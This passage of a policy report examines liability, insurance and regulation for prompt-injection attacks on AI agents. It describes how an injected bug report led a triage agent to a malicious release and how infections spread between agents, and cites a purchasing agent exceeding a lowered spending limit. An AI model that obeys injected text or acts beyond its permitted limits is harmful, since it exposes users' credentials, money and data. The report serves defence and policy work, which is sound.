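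The new EU directive would not have helped the victims much either, even if the attack had come a year later. Cline could argue that it never put the altered version on the market, because the attacker did. A claimant might reply that the earlier version was already defective because its updates were insecure. Anthropic would probably not be liable as the maker of a defective component, because Cline used its model to sort bug reports and did not include it in the program that users installed. Most of the victims were also probably using their computers for work, which would have limited their claims.

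### What insurers will cover

Even a company that is clearly liable can pay only what it has, so victims often depend on its insurance. Insurers can cover large risks as long as the losses don't all happen at once. Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 companies in the earlier example, each with a 1% chance of a breach per year, and each breach costs $1 million. If the breaches are independent, $20 million in reserve will nearly always cover a year's losses. If they all depend on one shared flaw, the insurer needs $1 billion for a bad year, and few insurers could hold that much in reserve for one kind of risk.

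After the NotPetya attack, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties later settled. Also in 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London began to require cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Policies can also limit cover when no war is involved. The insurer Chubb, for example, has sold cyber policies with separate limits for "widespread events", including attacks through the software supply chain. After the CrowdStrike failure, Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion that the largest US companies lost.

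Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG had no immediate plans to do so. General liability policies mostly cover injuries and damaged property, so the Verisk exclusions matter less for stolen data than exclusions in cyber and professional liability policies would. There is little public evidence on how many of those policies excluded losses caused by injected agents in 2026.

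An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI can still leave a gap. If it covers only "unauthorised access", the insurer might object that the agent used a valid credential and acted within its permissions. Some companies now sell policies written for AI failures. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering one through Lloyd's underwriters in 2025. Reed Smith advises companies that sell in Europe to check their product liability, cyber and professional policies against the new directive, because it makes them liable for some kinds of damage that older policies may not cover, such as lost data.

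Insurance for AI agents is hard to price because agents spread faster than insurers can collect claims data. Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, that OpenClaw gained 80,000 stars on GitHub within days in late January 2026 and had more than 260,000 by March. Most business policies run for a year. If an insurer had asked clients about their software in early January, none would have mentioned OpenClaw, but many could have been running it by spring.

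## What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Liability rules determine who pays after an attack causes damage. Regulators can also require companies to secure their systems beforehand and to report incidents while other organisations still have time to protect themselves. The European Union has written some of these duties into law. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore rely mostly on advice, at least for agents.

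### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's security duties fall mainly on suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. These suppliers must test their models by attacking them, protect the models and the computers they run on, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a supplier to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

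Protecting a model mostly means guarding it against theft and tampering, so it is unclear how much resistance to prompt injection the Act demands. The duty to report serious incidents covers only those that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of a publishing token does not qualify, though a large leak of private data might. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories promise to report within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

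The Act also assigns responsibility along the value chain, but mostly for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changes it, takes over the original maker's duties. Component suppliers must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs, unless the component is free and open-source and isn't a general-purpose model. The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring.

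Sorting bug reports isn't a high-risk use under the Act, so the Act would hardly apply to Cline in an attack like the one it suffered. It would apply mainly to Anthropic, even though Anthropic's tool kept strangers out by default and Cline turned that protection off.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to the problem because it covers software in general. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any malicious exploitation of a vulnerability in their product and any severe incident that affects the product's security. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users. The Act's preamble gives the example of an attacker who gets malicious code into a company's channel for security updates, which is close to what happened at Cline.

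The malicious release was gone within a day, as in the LiteLLM and Trivy attacks, so the deadline would have been too slow to stop people from installing it. A warning the next day can still prompt victims to replace stolen credentials before an attacker uses them.

The duty also starts too late to have helped with Adnan Khan's unanswered warnings to Cline. He had found a flaw in the project's workflow rather than in the product, and at first there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Most of the Act's other duties begin on December 11, 2027, when manufacturers will need a policy for handling researchers' reports and will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay.

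Volunteers who publish free software outside a commercial activity are exempt. Foundations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use count as "stewards", with lighter duties and no fines. Their duties also begin in December 2027, and from then on a manufacturer that builds an open-source component into its product must check the component with due care and tell its maintainers about any vulnerability it finds. These rules put most of the burden on companies that profit from free code. They help less when a project runs a program like Trivy only during development and doesn't ship it to customers.

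### A cascade in which everyone complies

Damage can pass through several firms without any of them clearly breaking either law. Suppose a model's supplier has tested it and documented its limits. A software company uses the model to sort bug reports, and a bug report containing an injected prompt leads to a malicious release, which the company reports within a day. The package registry had accepted a valid token, and thousands of customers had installed the update promptly, as security experts advise.

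The Cyber Resilience Act deals best with fan-out, because one manufacturer is responsible for the bad release and has to warn its users. The manufacturer reports through a shared platform, and national response teams pass the reports on to their counterparts in countries where the product is available.

Attacks that spread from one product to another are harder to detect, because each manufacturer reports on its own product and none has to trace a stolen credential to the next one. If the reporting duty had applied in March 2026, the companies behind Trivy and LiteLLM might have filed separate reports five days apart, and someone at a response team would have had to notice the connection.

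A common-cause failure might go unreported. If one email hijacks agents at a thousand small companies, each company's loss may be too small to count as serious under any law. NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy and health, requires reports of significant incidents but does not cover most small firms.

The agent's developer might have to report instead, if susceptibility to injection counts as a vulnerability. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. That seems broad enough to include susceptibility to injection, at least for agents that people install on their own computers. Developers would then have to report a weakness that nobody knows how to remove completely. The duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to know how the authorities will interpret it.

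### What is binding in the United States

Most American guidance on agents comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose publications are voluntary for private companies. According to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST launched a programme on agents on February 17, 2026, with consultations on agent security and how agents should identify themselves. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that NIST also planned sessions to hear from people in finance, health care and education.

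The work is still at an early stage. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use, and it plans "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which NIST last updated on October 20, still lists the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. (A September executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term doesn't mean a more powerful kind of system.) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series by NIST staff on agent identity on October 27. On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, and it is accepting comments until December 18.

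*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes closest to a plan for responding to a compromise that is already spreading. NIST's AI centre wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Several would also limit an agent compromised by prompt injection, such as restricting its network access to an approved list and building a way to shut it down quickly.

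However, the document is about agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. A footnote classifies actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because the attacker gave the instruction, so an injection can't be the primary cause of what the document calls a control incident. The distinction makes sense in theory but could be hard to apply during an incident, because investigators may not know for days whether a hostile page redirected the agent. A company would do better to have one procedure for stopping an agent, whatever the cause.

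The last three practices are for developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Victims can't require developers to follow any of them, which supports this argument.

Some general American rules on incident reporting are binding. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, the largest AI developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. In 2022 Congress ordered wider reporting for critical infrastructure, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline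 for the detailed rule.

### Advice from national cyber agencies

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre assumes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. David C, writing for the centre, says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model. He tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" injection. He also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack.

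On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance written jointly by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also warns that one compromised agent can cause cascading failures by exploiting other agents' trust.

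The guidance describes an agent that approves purchases and has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

Sorting bug reports seems harmless, but the agent that did it at Cline could write to files that a release workflow used. The rule therefore works only if the deployer judges risk by everything the agent can reach, rather than by its task alone. The six agencies' more specific advice deals with this access better. They want every agent to have its own identity in a registry, and any agent not listed there to be refused access. They also recommend credentials that expire when the job is done and logs that agents can't change.

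Another recommendation is to have several agents approve moderate-risk actions. This helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and copies of one model often miss the same attack.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. The authority asks organisations to limit the risks before deployment, keep people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework is more permissive than the joint guidance because it lets organisations match the limits to the risk of each use. Neither document gives any authority the power to intervene when a compromise spreads from one company to another.

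### Banks that depend on the same models

Financial supervisors have thought for longer about the risk of firms failing together. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, warned that banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a similar concern in April 2025 about weaknesses in widely used models. Both bodies were worried about bad decisions and outages as well as attacks.

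The EU has gone beyond warnings with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which since January 2025 has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and report major incidents. Supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and inspect it directly. Their first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

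A bank may access a model through one of those clouds, so supervisors can see some of the dependence. But checking that a cloud service stays available doesn't test whether the model behind it will follow instructions in a stranger's email. Still, DORA, unlike the other laws, provides a way to identify a supplier whose failure would affect many firms at once.

### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

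The Australian government's August 2026 framework deals most directly with cascades between firms. Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may agree on common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no shared rules. The framework makes no policy recommendations, but it identifies who could act on each risk.

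It describes two kinds of contagion. An infection can spread through messages between agents, changing its wording as it goes. It can also spread between agents that never communicate, if they use the same tool or read the same website. For example, an attacker might alter a popular translation service so that its answers carry instructions, which would then reach agents at dozens of unconnected companies.

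The framework cites a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence that attackers try this. The study found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, 60 of which were duplicates from one account. It counted attempts whether or not they infected an agent. A separate disclosure showed that outsiders could edit existing posts, so a post might become malicious after someone had checked it.

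For organisations that share rules, Reid and colleagues suggest these controls, among others:

- Agents communicate only through approved and monitored channels.
- Each piece of text carries a tag showing where it came from, and keeps the tag as agents pass it on.
- An extra step rewords messages between agents, to break up hostile instructions.
- Each organisation signs a record of its own agents' actions, so that investigators can join the records together.
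- The organisations test their agents together and agree in advance how to respond to a leak.

The AgentWorm results suggest that rewording would slow a worm, but it could also remove the signs that a document is forged.

On the open internet, nobody is in place to run most of these controls. Reid and colleagues find no trusted issuer of identities for agents, no reliable way to announce that an identity is no longer valid, and no body that could stop a cascade across several platforms. Companies also tend not to disclose failures for fear of embarrassment.

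The framework is partly meant for future systems. In mid-2026 its researchers found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose, and that agents facing customers usually had narrow tasks. Agreeing on common rules would be easier now, while few systems depend on the alternatives, but there is little field evidence about which rules would work.

### Sharing incident reports

Reporting has the widest official support of the measures proposed for a cascade in progress. The rules already overlap:

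| Rule | Who reports | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Suppliers of the most capable models | Without undue delay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | 24 hours |
| NIS2 | Organisations in important sectors | 24 hours |
| DORA | Financial firms | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |
| US disclosure rule | Listed companies | Four business days after finding it material |
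| California law | The largest AI developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Companies complain about having to report the same incident several times, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws. Dozens of security specialists raised a more serious objection in an open letter of October 2023, warning that telling governments about vulnerabilities before a fix existed would create a list that spies and criminals would want to steal. The final Cyber Resilience Act only partly addresses this objection, by letting response teams delay passing on a report in exceptional cases.

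In the Trivy attack, Aqua found the malicious release within hours, but the European Commission noticed nothing for five days. A warning to the right person on the first day could have let the Commission cancel its stolen cloud key. Reporting an attack to an authority helps only if the people whose credentials are exposed hear about it and act.

### Identifying agents and keeping logs

The six cyber agencies and Singapore want to trace each agent to someone responsible, and NIST is working on how to do it. Few people object in principle, but suppliers may adopt incompatible systems, and people who run their own agents have no obvious issuer for their agents' IDs. On Moltbook, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

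Identifiers, like the signed messages in the six-agent test, make impersonation harder but don't stop a hijacked agent from using its own valid identity. Logs are more useful for finding who else has been exposed, but they contain private messages and business secrets, so a shared log would be an attractive target for attackers.

### Cancelling credentials in an emergency

Cancelling a credential can stop an attack even when nobody knows how it began. The joint guidance favours credentials that expire quickly, which limits the damage even if the theft goes unnoticed. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA issued new guidance in December as AI-driven attacks became more common. The article is about attackers who use AI, but stolen credentials also matter in prompt injection.

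In past incidents, cancelling credentials worked when someone cancelled the right ones in time. Cline and Trivy's maintainers each missed at least one exposed credential on their first attempt. In the Salesloft case, the companies cancelled all of Drift's access tokens at once on August 20, 2025, which cut off the attackers' access to hundreds of customers. By then the attackers had been copying data for more than a week.

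Agents add a further delay if they don't check their permissions often. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent goes over the new limit because it checked only at the start. If agents check once a day, a cancelled permission will last another 12 hours on average. Checking before every important action removes most of that delay, but it makes the agents dependent on a central service that could fail.

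An emergency stop across many companies is more controversial. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and package registries can block a bad release, but nobody has tested a halt that covers agents on several platforms. An operator that stopped thousands of businesses because of a false alarm might not be legally protected. An attacker might also trigger the alarm on purpose.

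### Duties on widely used components

The EU's approach to critical financial suppliers could extend to models, code hosts and package registries that many organisations rely on. The case for this is that one company can protect thousands of others. In Wang and colleagues' scan, workflows were rarely exploitable when they used an action that kept strangers out by default, which supports this argument. The scan wasn't a controlled test, but it is better evidence than most of the other proposals have. GitHub and npm have since tightened their defaults without a specific legal duty.

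Opposition has come mainly from open-source groups. In 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, the Python Software Foundation and others protested that early drafts of the Cyber Resilience Act would burden people who give software away. Lawmakers responded with the exemption for volunteers and the lighter rules for stewards. A similar compromise could exempt small projects and give large hosts and registries duties such as setting safe defaults and having a tested way to withdraw bad releases.

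Such duties would need frequent revision. For instance, a rule requiring projects to follow their host's official examples would have spread the flaw in GitHub's template for summarising bug reports.
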